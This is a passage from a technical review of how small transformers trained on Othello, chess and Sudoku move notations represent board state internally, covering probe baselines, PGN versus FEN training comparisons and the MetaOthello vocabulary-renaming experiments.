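| Also whether the square was among the last four moves, who played there, and its distance from the last move | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Also whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago | 0.80 | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The features in the last row describe the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. That board is correct for four squares in five (0.81 with mine/yours labels). The linear black/white probe scores below this baseline, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model computes flips. The best linear probe of Li and colleagues, at 79.6%, does not exceed the baseline either. The linear mine/yours probe scores far above it, and only the effect of flips can account for most of the difference.

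The figure of 45% for the nonlinear probe needs some care. Garg fitted each square's probes on about 4,700 positions, fewer than in the original work. Li and colleagues reached 98.3% with the same kind of probe. If the floor is 0.80 for their games too, that amounts to

(0.983 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.91,

or 91% of the distance. So colour is present in the activations, but it takes more labelled examples to read it. In mine/yours coordinates a linear probe was nearly perfect with the smaller sample. For an overseer who has few labelled examples, this difference could matter a great deal.

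The floor also shows that an untrained network can be too weak a comparison. The nonlinear probe reached about 74% on the untrained Othello-GPT, six points less than the imaginary board without flips. A probe with 78% accuracy would have beaten the untrained network and still added nothing to what the list of placements gives away. Garg's floor isn't final either, since a feature set that approximated flips by some crude rule would raise it. (Garg also applied this method to published probes for truth and for users' demographics, with mixed results.)

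### Chess-GPT and the choice of character

Othello-GPT's text has one token per move, so the board is definite after every token. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen trained Chess-GPT, a family of small transformers, on PGN records split into single characters. The vocabulary has 32 characters, and a move such as "Nf3" takes three tokens. In a 16-layer model trained on games played by the chess engine Stockfish, linear probes got 99.2% of squares right.

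In a later paper, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen trained models on 16 million human games. Probes reached 99.6% accuracy on a 16-layer model and 99.1% on an 8-layer one, compared with about 75% on untrained networks.

These percentages are per square. With 99.2% of squares correct, the average board has about half a square wrong, so up to about half of the boards could contain a mistake. The score also includes many easy squares. Early in a game most pieces are still where they started, so the length of the text predicts much of the board. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They scored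 it with F1, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for none. After the first layer, where linear probes find very little board information, the autoencoder's features still reconstructed the board with an F1 of 0.52. This fell to 0.01 when the researchers stopped counting pieces on their starting squares. The same change lowered the F1 of a linear probe after layer 6 only from 0.99 to 0.98.

All of these scores come from probes applied at particular characters. Karvonen probed for the board state at the full stop after each move number, where the next character begins White's move, and at the space before each of Black's moves. Karvonen and colleagues report that linear probes find little board information at some other characters. In the middle of a move, such as after the "f" in "Nf3", the correct board state is unclear because the move is only partly written.

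This uneven pattern fits the theory that features form where the model needs them for prediction. In the text "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", the model must choose a piece or a pawn's file after "2.", and a good choice depends on the whole board. After "Nf3", it mainly has to predict a space, and it can retrieve anything it needs for the next decision from earlier characters again. PGN therefore affects whether a model needs to represent the board and at which characters an observer can find that representation. A researcher who probed only the last character of each move might conclude that the model represents the board poorly.

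The spelling of PGN affects individual facts too. Karvonen and colleagues fitted linear probes for a list of chess concepts after layer 6 of the eight-layer model:

| Fact | F1, trained model | F1, untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Which squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Which squares the player can legally move to | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Two pieces of one kind can move to the same square | 0.72 | 0.13 |
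| There is a pin on the board | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The perfect score for check is weak evidence that the model works out check from the position, because PGN writes a "+" after a checking move and the model only has to carry that information forward a few characters. The untrained network scores zero here even though the answer is in the text, so it is again a poor baseline. The fourth row covers a fact needed to write moves such as "Nge2" in PGN. At the full stop, though, the model is only about to choose the piece, and whether that piece needs a file letter matters one character later. That may be why the probe is far from perfect, but confirming it would require probes at other characters. The linear probe also does poorly on pins, for which the notation has no symbol.

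Karvonen also tested whether Chess-GPT uses its internal representation of the board. He removed a piece that the model was about to move from this representation by subtracting the probe's vector for that piece. Before the edit, only 41% of the 16-layer model's moves were legal on the board without the piece, mostly because the model kept moving the missing piece. After the edit, 92% were legal. The edit sometimes also made other pieces less distinct in the representation.

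Probe accuracy for the board state peaked at layer 6 of 8 in the small model and reached a similar level only around layer 12 of 16 in the large one. Six layers are evidently enough to compute the board with high accuracy, but the large model used about twice as many.

In human games, the latent state includes the players' skill as well as the board. The text doesn't give the players' ratings, but a player's strength helps to predict the next move. Probes on the 16-layer model told strong players (rated above 2050) from weak ones (below 1550) with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for an untrained network. Adding a vector for high skill to the model's activations raised its win rate against Stockfish's weakest level from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that started after 20 random moves.

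### The Sudoku model and the unit of representation

For both board games, researchers divided the state into squares and found a representation that matches this division. A Sudoku experiment gives a different result. A Sudoku puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid in which each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, column and three-by-three box. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps of a program that solves these puzzles. Each of 729 tokens names a cell and its digit, such as "R3C5=9". The text lists the given digits first, then a marker, then the program's placements and any guesses it has to take back. The model solves 97.5% of new puzzles.

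At the marker, Kniazev and Fijalkow fitted three families of linear probes:

- Probes for the digit in a given cell reached at most 80% accuracy.
- Probes for the digits that a given cell could still take were perfect in layers 4 to 6.
- Probes for whether a given digit already appears in a given row, column or box were perfect from the middle layers onward.

The text is organized by cell, but the model's representation is organized by row, column and box. The probe directions for a cell's possible digits are combinations of the directions for its row, column and box. For the same digit, the directions for two cells have a cosine similarity of about 0.33 if the cells share only one of these groups, about 0.65 if they share a box and also a row or column, and close to zero if they share none.

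This is because the model needs to know which cells are empty and which digits each row, column and box still lacks to choose the next placement. It doesn't need to know which filled cell holds the 5 in row 1. Kniazev and Fijalkow also left the given digits out of the loss, so the model never had to predict them.

By Garg's standard, however, none of these probes shows that the model computed anything difficult. A valid row contains each digit at most once, so the number of tokens from "R1C1=5" to "R1C9=5" in the text is one if row 1 has a 5 and zero if it doesn't. A linear classifier given a list of the tokens so far would answer this perfectly, and would do the same for the contents of any cell, so the floor for both facts is 100%. The experiment does show which facts the model gathers at the marker and which remain only at the tokens that state them. A digit in a filled cell is also present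 in that cell's row, column and box, and a probe could often guess the digit from those three facts, so the score of 80% for cell contents need not mean that the model partly gathers them.

The model's width may also have mattered. The residual stream has 576 dimensions, fewer than the 729 needed for a separate direction for every digit in every cell, but more than the 243 needed for every digit in every group.

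Two kinds of intervention suggest that the model uses the groups. Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the activations to indicate that a digit was already present in the row, column and box of the cell the model was about to fill. This changed the model's top choice in 99% of cases in the middle layers. But it did so in at least 95% of cases in every layer, including early ones where the representation had not yet formed, so some of the effect could be general disturbance. The second test, which was more specific, targeted attention heads that specialize in one region of the grid. When the researchers replaced such a head's output with its average, illegal placements became more probable in that region and slightly less probable in a comparable one.

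### One text format per model

Each of these models learned from a single kind of text. The experiments show that a model can form a readable internal state from a given format, but not that the format caused the state to take the form it did. Comparing Othello-GPT, Chess-GPT and the Sudoku model doesn't isolate the effect of notation, because they also differ in their rules, training data and tokens.

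Mine/yours coordinates might arise because Othello move lists leave out whose turn it is, or because the rules are the same for both players. Chess helps separate these explanations because PGN marks the turn by putting a number before each of White's moves. Karvonen still found signs of mine/yours coordinates in chess. A linear probe for white and black pieces across all moves reached only 86%, well below the probes that Karvonen fitted separately for each player's turns. However, the separate probes also read different characters, a full stop for White and a space for Black, and the model may represent the board differently at each. Karvonen and colleagues found more direct evidence in a feature that responds to a knight on e2 when Black is to move and to a knight on e7 when White is. These situations are the same from the point of view of the player to move. The symmetry of the rules therefore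 looks like the more important cause, but a proper test would train two Othello models on the same games and add the player's colour to each move for only one of them.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the same Othello move lists. When trained on all 20 million random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1%. A linear map could match one model's representations to another's with up to 99% accuracy, even when it was fitted without paired examples. The different networks therefore learned similar representations, although the comparison used the final layer, where some similarity is inevitable among models that predict the same moves. Because all seven models were trained on the same text and the same game, the result can't separate the influence of the text from that of the game.

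The training games matter even when the notation stays the same. In the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, the best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong, compared with 1.7% for the version trained on random games. The championship set was far smaller and its moves were strategic instead of random, so the gap in error has at least two possible causes. The same question about data arises for a model trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, while the MetaOthello experiments rename the squares and keep the rules.

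## Training on move lists compared with training on board states

To test how notation affects a model, researchers must train at least two models on different notations. The smallest change is to add a few hints about the board to an otherwise unchanged move list.

### Naming some of the pieces

The piece letters that Toshniwal and colleagues inserted into UCI text are hints of this kind. They call the method randomly annotated piece types: during training, each move has a fixed probability of getting a letter in front of it. For the opening e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 the token sequences look like this:

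| Version | Tokens in training | Tokens at test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain UCI | e2 e4 e7 e5 g1 f3 | e2 e4 e7 e5 g1 f3 |
| Letters before 15% of moves (one possible draw) | e2 e4 **P** e7 e5 g1 f3 | e2 e4 e7 e5 g1 f3 |
| Letters before every move, also at test | **P** e2 e4 **P** e7 e5 **N** g1 f3 | Same as in training |

When each UCI move begins with the piece's letter, the model has to follow "N" with the square of a knight of the right colour, so its loss at that token directly reflects how well it tracks the knights' positions. In plain UCI the model also predicts the starting square, but it has to choose among all the pieces that could move, so a poor prediction may only mean that it misjudged which one the player would move.

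The letters also let a researcher test whether a model tracks where the pieces are. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, White's knights are on f3 and b1. If the researcher adds "N" to the record, a model that tracks the board should predict one of those squares next, and "B" should produce f1 or c1. A model trained on plain UCI has no training on the letters, so the researcher can only supply a starting square and check which destination the model predicts. After f3, the legal destinations are d2, g1, h4, g5 and e5.

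The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games, and tested it on 1,000 positions that arose after 51 to 100 moves, counting both players' moves. They used validation to choose the share of annotated moves, which was 25% for the two smaller training sets and 15% for the largest. Each cell in the table below gives the result for plain UCI, then for training with random letters.

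| Training games | Perplexity per move | Legal ending square, piece that actually moved | Legal ending square, another movable piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 23.6 → 15.9 | 74.0% → 88.4% | 65.5% → 80.4% |
| 50,000 | 11.6 → 10.4 | 92.9% → 94.9% | 85.8% → 87.9% |
| 200,000 | 7.7 → 7.4 | 97.7% → 97.0% | 91.9% → 93.1% |

Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so 23.6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23.6 equally likely moves. The letters lowered the loss by about 0.40 per move with 15,000 games and 0.04 with 200,000. The drop from 97.7% to 97.0% amounts to seven prompts in a thousand, which is within sampling error. A transformer can evidently learn where the pieces are from plain move lists if there are enough games, and the letters mainly help it learn this from fewer.

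Naming the piece improved the model's knowledge of piece types but did little for facts that involve several pieces at once. With 15,000 games, the model trained on plain UCI chose a square that the piece could never reach by its own way of moving in 168 of the 1,000 prompts, and adding the piece letters reduced this to 20. Moves through an occupied square rose from 48 to 58, and moves that left the player's own king in check fell from 40 to 38. Some increase in blocked moves is expected, because a model that has learned that the piece is a rook can now try to move it along a blocked line.

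Toshniwal and colleagues asked the annotated model for the location of a piece of the type that moved next in the game. It named a legal starting square in 91.3% of cases when trained on 15,000 games, 98.2% with 50,000 and 100% with 200,000. When they asked about a different piece type, the model trained on 200,000 games did so in 99.6% of cases. These tests measure the model's output, and the researchers fitted no probes. But the tests come closer to measuring a representation than playing strength does, because the answer depends much less on strategy.

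The letters act both as prediction targets and as extra input. The randomly annotated model gets no letters at test, so its improvement must come from what it learned in training. With 15,000 games, it reached 88.4% legal ending squares. The model given letters everywhere, including at test, reached 87.0%, with only one error about piece type but 99 about blocked paths. The letters could still have helped as input during training, even without the added supervision, because each one makes the square after it easier to predict.

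The benefit does not carry over to every architecture. The same letters raised the accuracy of an LSTM, an older recurrent network, from 73.8% to 77.5% with 50,000 games, but lowered it slightly with 15,000 and with 200,000. When the transformer could attend only to the last 50 tokens instead of the whole record, its share of legal ending squares fell from 92.9% to 86.0% with 50,000 games. The text that identifies a piece may be far back in a move list, whereas a FEN string always has it within a few dozen characters.

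### PGN against FEN

*Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, by Junkin and Nathanson, has the most direct comparison of the two kinds of notation. They trained three models for 200,000 steps each and measured how often each model chose the move that the chess engine Stockfish rated best.

| | PGN model | FEN model, unrestricted attention | FEN model, causal attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The moves so far | The board | The board and a list of all legal moves |
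| Starting point | Random weights, 50 million parameters | Random weights, 50 million parameters | Pretrained Llama, 1.3 billion parameters |
| What a token can attend to | Earlier tokens | All tokens | Earlier tokens |
| Training data | About a billion games, Stockfish as White against weaker engines | Positions from online play, labelled with Stockfish's best move | The same positions and labels |
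| Target | Every move of the game, character by character | The best move, as one token | The best move, as a few tokens |
| Stockfish's preferred move | About 40% | Over 60% | About 58% |
| Estimated Elo rating | 2000, as White only | 2680 | 2630 |

The differences in playing strength are large, since a 400-point Elo lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. Junkin and Nathanson attribute them to the fact that only the PGN model has to reconstruct the board. The experiment can't establish this, because no two columns in the table differ only in notation.

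The difference in training targets could explain much of the difference in the models' results. The PGN model learned to predict both sides' moves, and Black's moves came from engines rated from 1200 to 3100. About half of its training signal therefore rewarded it for imitating engines that were usually weaker than Stockfish. The FEN models learned to predict only moves that Stockfish recommended. The PGN model also saw only positions that arise when a very strong player has White, and it lost all its games when it had to play Black.

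The pretrained Llama model shows that a model with causal attention can learn to play well from FEN, the question that most interested Junkin and Nathanson. Comparing it with the PGN model doesn't isolate the effect of the notation either, because Llama had 26 times as many parameters and had already been trained on a large amount of text. They also trained Pythia, a pretrained model with 140 million parameters, on FEN. It won games only against the six weakest of eleven Stockfish settings, so a board description by itself does not produce a strong player.

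Llama's prompt listed every legal move, so it only had to copy one to reach its 99.91% rate of legal moves. The list used PGN's move notation, which marks captures with "x", checks with "+" and checkmates with "#", so it also revealed some tactics. All the results come from a single run per model, because each run took about three weeks. The FEN positions came from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), which had already noted many caveats to comparing engines that see the whole game with models that see only the board, including different training methods.

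It is also unclear whether merged tokens were what prevented learning. Llama and Pythia learned from FEN only after Junkin and Nathanson made every character a token, but they replaced the digits for empty squares with full stops at the same time. This changed "r1bqk2r" to "r.bqk..r" and put each square at a fixed place in the string. Either change may have been enough, and they did not test them separately.

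Junkin and Nathanson did not probe any of the models, so their experiment does not measure internal representations. A FEN model could choose better moves because it represents the board better than a model trained on move lists, or because it forms an equally good representation a few layers earlier, leaving more of the network for choosing a move.

### How hard is it to replay the moves?

If the PGN model plays worse because it has to reconstruct the board, reconstruction should be difficult for a network of its size. Walker and Lyons measured that difficulty separately with *Chess-World-Model*. Their models read UCI moves from 10 million human games, with one token for each complete move, and must output the full position after every move. The position consists of 75 labels, one for each square and eleven for the side to move, castling, en passant and the move counters. An answer counts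 as exact only if all 75 are right.

They compared a transformer with three recurrent designs, which keep a summary of the game and update it at each move. The transformer was far behind with one or two layers. With four layers and 17 to 21 million parameters, all four designs exactly reconstructed between 99.85% and 99.94% of positions in new human games. A network less than half the size of Junkin and Nathanson's PGN model can therefore replay ordinary games almost without error.

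This makes it doubtful that reconstruction alone explains a 20-percentage-point gap in best moves. The comparison isn't exact, though, because Walker and Lyons gave their models the correct board after every move, whereas a model trained on PGN has to learn on its own that tracking the board is useful. The PGN model also reads moves as separate characters, and must then use its remaining layers to choose a move.

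The models did worse on games of random legal moves, even when Walker and Lyons cut these to the lengths of human games. The four-layer models got 92.5% to 98.1% of these positions exactly right, and the six-layer models 96.6% to 99.0%. On full-length random games, which are longer, the best model reached about 80%. One recurrent model dropped from 98.7% on the shortened games to 61.2% on the full ones. Part of the near-perfect score on human games must therefore come from familiarity with how people play. A FEN string of a bizarre position is about as easy to read as one of an ordinary position, so the advantage of a board description should be greatest in long and unusual games. Measuring average playing strength against an engine would largely hide this advantage.

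*Chess-World-Model* uses one way of writing moves, and Walker and Lyons name other tokenizations as future work. There is some evidence on PGN and UCI from a model with almost the same name as Karvonen's Chess-GPT. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ChessGPT*, fine-tuned a language model with three billion parameters on games, chess books, forum posts and exercises that included converting both notations to FEN. They then scored its FEN strings by their similarity to the correct ones:

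| Length of game | From UCI | From PGN |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Medium | 89.9% | 94.8% |
| Long | 85.7% | 95.4% |

The gap between the notations grows with the length of the game, possibly because UCI omits piece names and the model has to trace each piece back through more moves. But practice could also explain the gap, since the training data contained over 20 million full games in PGN, while UCI appeared mainly in the exercises. After further training for conversation, the same model scored 81.4% from UCI and 82.7% from PGN on long games, so little of the gap remained. String similarity is also a lenient measure, because a FEN string with one misplaced piece still matches the correct string almost everywhere.

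### Changing the format in post-training

Experiments in post-training, the stage that adapts a pretrained model to particular tasks, have so far found little difference between using move lists and using board descriptions. Many developers assume that language models understand board descriptions better. *ChessArena* (2025), a competition in which language models play each other, uses FEN, a text notation for board states, because its designers consider it clearer and more direct for models.

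In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on chess puzzles. Each model wrote out its reasoning and picked a move, and a separate chess network rewarded it according to the estimated chance of winning after that move. They described the position in FEN, as a PGN record or in both, and all three versions performed about equally well.

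The models may have made little use of either notation, so this result may not show that the notation doesn't matter. Before training, Hwang and colleagues gave six versions of such models a FEN string and between one and five moves, and asked for the resulting FEN. All six scored 0.0%. The main training prompt also listed the legal moves. With the list, the models levelled off at 25% to 30% of puzzles solved, and without it they learned nothing meaningful. If most of the usable information came from the list, changing the rest of the prompt would have had little effect.

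For example, in one printed transcript, a smaller trained model, Qwen2.5-3B, describes the black king as being on a central square when it is in the corner on h8. The model still picks the right move, Qg7#, which the prompt had listed with the checkmate sign.

Models learned much better when the moves were in PGN's notation than in UCI. Hwang and colleagues suspect this is because PGN-style moves are more common in the pretraining text. Another possible explanation is that PGN marks captures, checks and mates, which is useful in tactical puzzles, while UCI does not. PGN moves also name the piece. Repeating the training with the marks removed from the PGN moves, or added to the UCI moves, could help separate the effect of familiarity from that of the extra information.

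*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* compared three ways of writing the board: FEN, FEN with spaces between the characters, and a plain-text diagram with one row per line and a full stop for each empty square. In a preliminary test on Qwen2.5 before any chess training, the three formats gave similar results. Without that training, the model produced a legal move in only 8% of positions, so the results had little room to differ. The researchers chose the diagram after reading the model's answers. Late in the project, they noticed that squares on the right edge of the board were tokenized inconsistently, because the tokenizer merged a full stop at the end of a row with the line break but kept a pawn and the line break separate.

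The researchers gave all their later models this diagram and varied what the models had to write. One training set asked direct questions about the board, such as whether a king was in check or how many legal moves a piece had. Like the piece letters of Toshniwal and colleagues, these questions turned facts about the position into training targets, but they did not help in the same way. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 72% of the model's moves were legal, compared with 73% for a similar recipe without the questions and 93% for a model trained to name the best move directly. The questions may have been too easy. In a test with a smaller model, the predicted probability soon exceeded 0.995 for 63% of all answer tokens and for 97% of those in questions about the balance of material. Choosing a good move requires many of the same facts and is much harder to learn by rote.

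Prompting experiments on larger models suggest that the effect of format shrinks as models improve. Hu and colleagues asked models to evaluate chess positions given in FEN and in an English description of the same board. GPT-5.1's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for 97.4% of positions, compared with 54.2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They queried each model once per text, so some of the disagreement may be normal variation between runs on the same prompt. Both texts also state the board directly, so the results don't show how these models would perform with a move list.

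### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained models on the same games in both a move list and a board notation, with the same loss, and applied the same probes to both. Several come close. Finzi and colleagues kept the games fixed and reversed the order of moves and board, but did not examine the models' internal representations. *MetaOthello* (2026) compares a model's internal boards for two versions of Othello that name the squares differently, but both versions are move lists. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) fits linear board probes to many chess models, all trained on UCI moves.

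Results on playing strength can't fill the gap, because how well a model plays doesn't reliably indicate how well it represents the board. A model that reads FEN could choose good moves by attending to the piece symbols in its input as needed, without gathering the position in one place where an overseer could read it. A model that reads moves might build an excellent internal board but have too few layers left to use it well.

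A suitable experiment needs three groups of models instead of two:

- one that reads the moves so far;
- one that reads only the board, with one character per square;
- one that reads the moves and then the board.

The moves determine the board, so the first group (moves only) and the third (moves and boards) have the same information, and a difference between them shows the effect of writing out the board. The second group (boards only) differs from the third only in lacking the move history, so a difference there shows the effect of the history. Comparing PGN with FEN directly mixes these two effects.

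In every group, the text would end with the same marker, followed by the next move in UCI, and only that move would count towards the loss. The models would share an architecture, a causal attention mask and a set of random seeds, and none would be pretrained. The target should be an engine's choice for the position, not a human move, because human moves also depend on the player's strength and plans, which the earlier moves partly reveal. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which trains models to imitate individual players, considers the history essential for modelling whole games. The dataset would also have to exclude positions that occurred earlier in the same game, since the engine's choice there can depend on the history too.

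The researchers would then fit probes at the marker in every layer for facts such as pinned pieces, attacked squares and undefended pieces. They would rescale the scores as Garg proposes, with a separate floor for each format. Interventions would show whether the models use the information that can be probed.

Changes in the scores from layer to layer would be especially informative. If replaying the moves only takes extra layers, the move-list models' scores should follow the same curve as the board models' scores a few layers later, and catch up before the last layer. A gap that persisted in the last layers, and in deeper models, would mean that the notation affects which facts a model represents. If the move-list models ended with higher scores, that would support the idea that models learn more from harder text.

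Counting only the final move towards the loss keeps the comparison fair, but ordinary training on move lists counts the prediction of every move. A second run with the usual loss would show how much this difference matters. That run should be practical, since Toshniwal and colleagues trained each of their transformers on 200,000 games in less than a day on a single consumer graphics card.

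## Renaming the tokens while keeping the rules

Renaming the squares of the board changes the text of a move list but not the moves it describes. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained transformers on Othello games written with two sets of square names and compared the models' internal representations of the board.

MetaOthello is a family of Othello variants played on the same board. The researchers generated 20 million games of random legal moves for each variant, then trained eight-layer models the same size as Othello-GPT. They trained some models on a single variant and others on two at once, using 40 million games, half from each variant.

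The Iago variant keeps the rules of ordinary Othello, called Classic, but renames the squares. According to the documentation of the *MetaOthello* dataset, a fixed permutation reassigns the 64 square tokens, so the token for C4 in a Classic game might mean H7 in an Iago game. Games aren't labeled by vocabulary, so a model trained on both has to infer the vocabulary from which moves would be legal. This is usually easy, because under a random permutation there is about a 77% chance that the two vocabularies share no tokens for the four possible first moves.

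Chawla and colleagues score a model's predictions Q against the true distribution of next moves P with

α = 1 − D(P ‖ Q) / D(P ‖ U),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and U is a uniform guess over all moves. A perfect model scores 1 and a uniform guess scores 0. The model trained only on Classic scored 0.995 and the one trained only on Iago 0.994, as expected from the renaming symmetry. The mixed model scored 0.992 on Classic and 0.991 on Iago. The symmetry doesn't predict how one network will store both kinds of game, and that is what makes the mixed model interesting.

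### Comparing two sets of directions

A linear probe for "my disc is on C4" is a direction in the residual stream. Two sets of directions can have the same shape but point different ways, so fitting a probe on Classic and another on Iago and taking the cosine between them can miss structure that the two share.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the probes gave these directions:

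| Fact | Classic | Iago |
|---|---|---|
| My disc is on C4 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| My disc is on C5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The cosine between the Classic and Iago directions is zero for both facts, so a Classic probe would be useless on an Iago game. Within each vocabulary, the cosine between the C4 and C5 directions is 0.6. A 90-degree rotation, from (x, y) to (−y, x), maps both Classic directions exactly onto the Iago ones.

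Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the best such turn. With one direction per row in the matrices A and B, it looks for the orthogonal matrix R that minimizes

‖A R − B‖².

The solution is R = U Vᵀ, where U Σ Vᵀ is the singular value decomposition of AᵀB. An orthogonal matrix can rotate and reflect, but it preserves all lengths and angles, so it can match the two sets perfectly only if they have the same shape.

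An imperfect match can still produce high cosines after alignment. If the Iago direction for C5 were (−1, 0), the two Iago directions would be at right angles, while the Classic ones are 53 degrees apart. The best rotation would divide this 37-degree mismatch equally between the two pairs, giving each a cosine of 0.95. A cosine after alignment therefore means little without a baseline.

Chawla and colleagues compared the 192 probe directions for each vocabulary, one per square and state, in each layer of the mixed models:

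| Variant mixed with Classic | What differs from Classic | Cosine before alignment | Cosine after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line flip | About 0.95 in early and late layers | Slightly higher |
| DelFlank | Enclosed discs disappear; the starting position and legal moves also differ | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | Only the names of the squares | 0.03 | 0.98 |

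The value of 0.03 is what random directions would give, so changing the rules but keeping the names moved the probe directions much less than changing the names but keeping the rules. Classic probes also worked almost as well as probes fitted on NoMidFlip and DelFlank games for editing the model's board in those games.

The baseline after alignment is high, with a cosine of 0.68 even when the researchers randomly shuffled the probe weights before aligning them. A rotation of the 512-dimensional residual stream has 130,816 adjustable numbers, more than the 98,304 in a set of 192 directions, and the researchers scored it on the same directions they had fitted it to. *DiffATS* (2026), which uses the same method to prepare data for image-generating and similar models, reports that alignment removes about 44% of the squared distance between random subspaces with a quarter as many dimensions as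 the surrounding space.

The baseline also depends on the kind of randomness. Independent random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so any two sets of them have almost the same shape. For two sets of 192 directions in 512 dimensions, the expected cosine after alignment is about 0.9. The 0.98 for Iago is higher than that too, but the gap is smaller than the gap between 0.98 and 0.68.

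### One rotation for the whole network

A test of the model's behaviour gives stronger evidence. Chawla and colleagues ran the mixed model on the same games in both vocabularies and fitted a single rotation from the Classic activations to the Iago ones, pooling all layers and positions. They then gave the model new Classic games, applied the rotation at one layer, and checked whether the model predicted the right moves in Iago's names.

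Without the rotation, the model confidently predicted Classic tokens, so its predictions were about 3.9 times as far from the correct Iago distribution as a uniform guess (α ≈ −2.9). Applying the rotation at any one of layers 1 to 7 made the model predict Iago moves almost as well as it does in real Iago games.

A rotation that works at layer 1 is less impressive than one that works at layer 7. Early in the network, the stream contains little more than the token vectors, and 512 dimensions are more than enough for a rotation to turn each Classic token into its Iago counterpart. The later layers can then compute the board as they would for any Iago game. By layer 7 the model has done most of that computation, so the rotation must also convert the results.

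At layer 8, the last one, the rotation worked for the first prediction but got worse as the game went on. Chawla and colleagues point out that no layers remain after it to process the rotated activations, and that a rotation pooled over all layers may fit the last one poorly. The lack of further layers can't be the whole explanation, because if the Classic and Iago activations at layer 8 differed by this rotation, the output step would receive the same input as in an Iago game. A poor fit seems the more likely cause, since the last layer has to encode the names of the next moves as well as the board. A rotation fitted to layer 8 alone would test this.

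The result doesn't show whether the model has one board or two, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. Two boards would fit in 512 dimensions. But the model could also use the same directions for both vocabularies and assign them to different squares. For example, one attention circuit could check whether a given token has appeared yet. If it has, C4 would be occupied in a Classic game and H7 in an Iago game. Pairing the probe directions by token instead of by square could show whether this happens.

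### Anchor tokens

An earlier experiment seems to conflict with this. *mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) treated each set of move names as a language and trained models of the same size on 20 million Othello games, each written in a randomly chosen language. Unlike in Iago, the languages shared no tokens except "anchors", which the researchers deliberately used for the same move in both languages.

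They fitted a small nonlinear probe on layer 6 in one language and applied it unchanged to the other. In the simplest languages, each move is one token. In a "split" language a move takes one to three tokens, and in a "compositional" language it takes two, one for the column and one for the row. The table shows the share of squares that the transferred probe got right, averaged over three training runs.

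| Second language (the first has one token per move) | No anchors | 1 anchor | 2 anchors | 4 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per move | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Split | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Compositional | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Without anchors, hardly anything transfers between languages, given that a probe that always answered "empty" would score about 0.47. A probe tested in its own language still reached 0.965 in a model trained without anchors, so the model represented the board in different coordinates for each language. For the simplest pair of languages, sharing two of about sixty moves was enough to align the representations.

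Interventions gave the same result. In a model without aligned languages, editing the board with a probe from the other language left 2.75 errors per position, no better than the 2.68 without any edit. The language's own probe left 0.28. In an aligned model, the other language's probe left 0.20 errors and the language's own probe left 0.19.

Anchors also work through a third language. When language A shared four anchors with B and four others with C, probes transferred between B and C with 0.97 accuracy, although B and C had no tokens in common. Anchors probably have this effect because their output weights are the same in every language that shares them. If the model predicts a shared token for D3 whenever D3 is a legal move, the squares that make D3 legal must push the final activations in the same direction in both languages.

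### Do the two results conflict?

The Iago result is compatible with the earlier paper's finding, which *MetaOthello* describes as showing that alignment across vocabularies requires anchors. Hua and colleagues tested whether two languages use the same coordinates, without trying a rotation. Their 0.53 without anchors corresponds to the cosine of 0.03 before alignment in the Iago experiment, and both indicate different coordinates. Whether a rotation would connect the languages in a model without anchors is untested, though the Iago result makes it likely.

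Iago also reuses every square token with a new meaning. The pass token presumably keeps its old meaning, since the permutation covers only the squares, but passes are rare, so it would do little to align the model's representations of the two boards. The reused tokens could lead the model to represent the boards in mismatched coordinates, since the same output weights have to serve a token that means C4 in one vocabulary and H7 in the other.

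Tokens with two meanings have had this effect in natural language. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) trained 24 bilingual models and varied which tokens the languages shared. When English shared only tokens of dissimilar meaning with a distant language such as Chinese, the model's vectors for those tokens became more alike across the two languages than its vectors for words that did correspond in meaning. Sharing these tokens still helped. After training on an English reasoning task with three possible answers, the English–Chinese model scored 36% in Chinese with no shared tokens, 56% with dissimilar ones and 63% with all the natural overlap. The "dissimilar" tokens were only the less similar half of the overlap, so many may still have had related meanings, unlike the scrambled squares in Iago.

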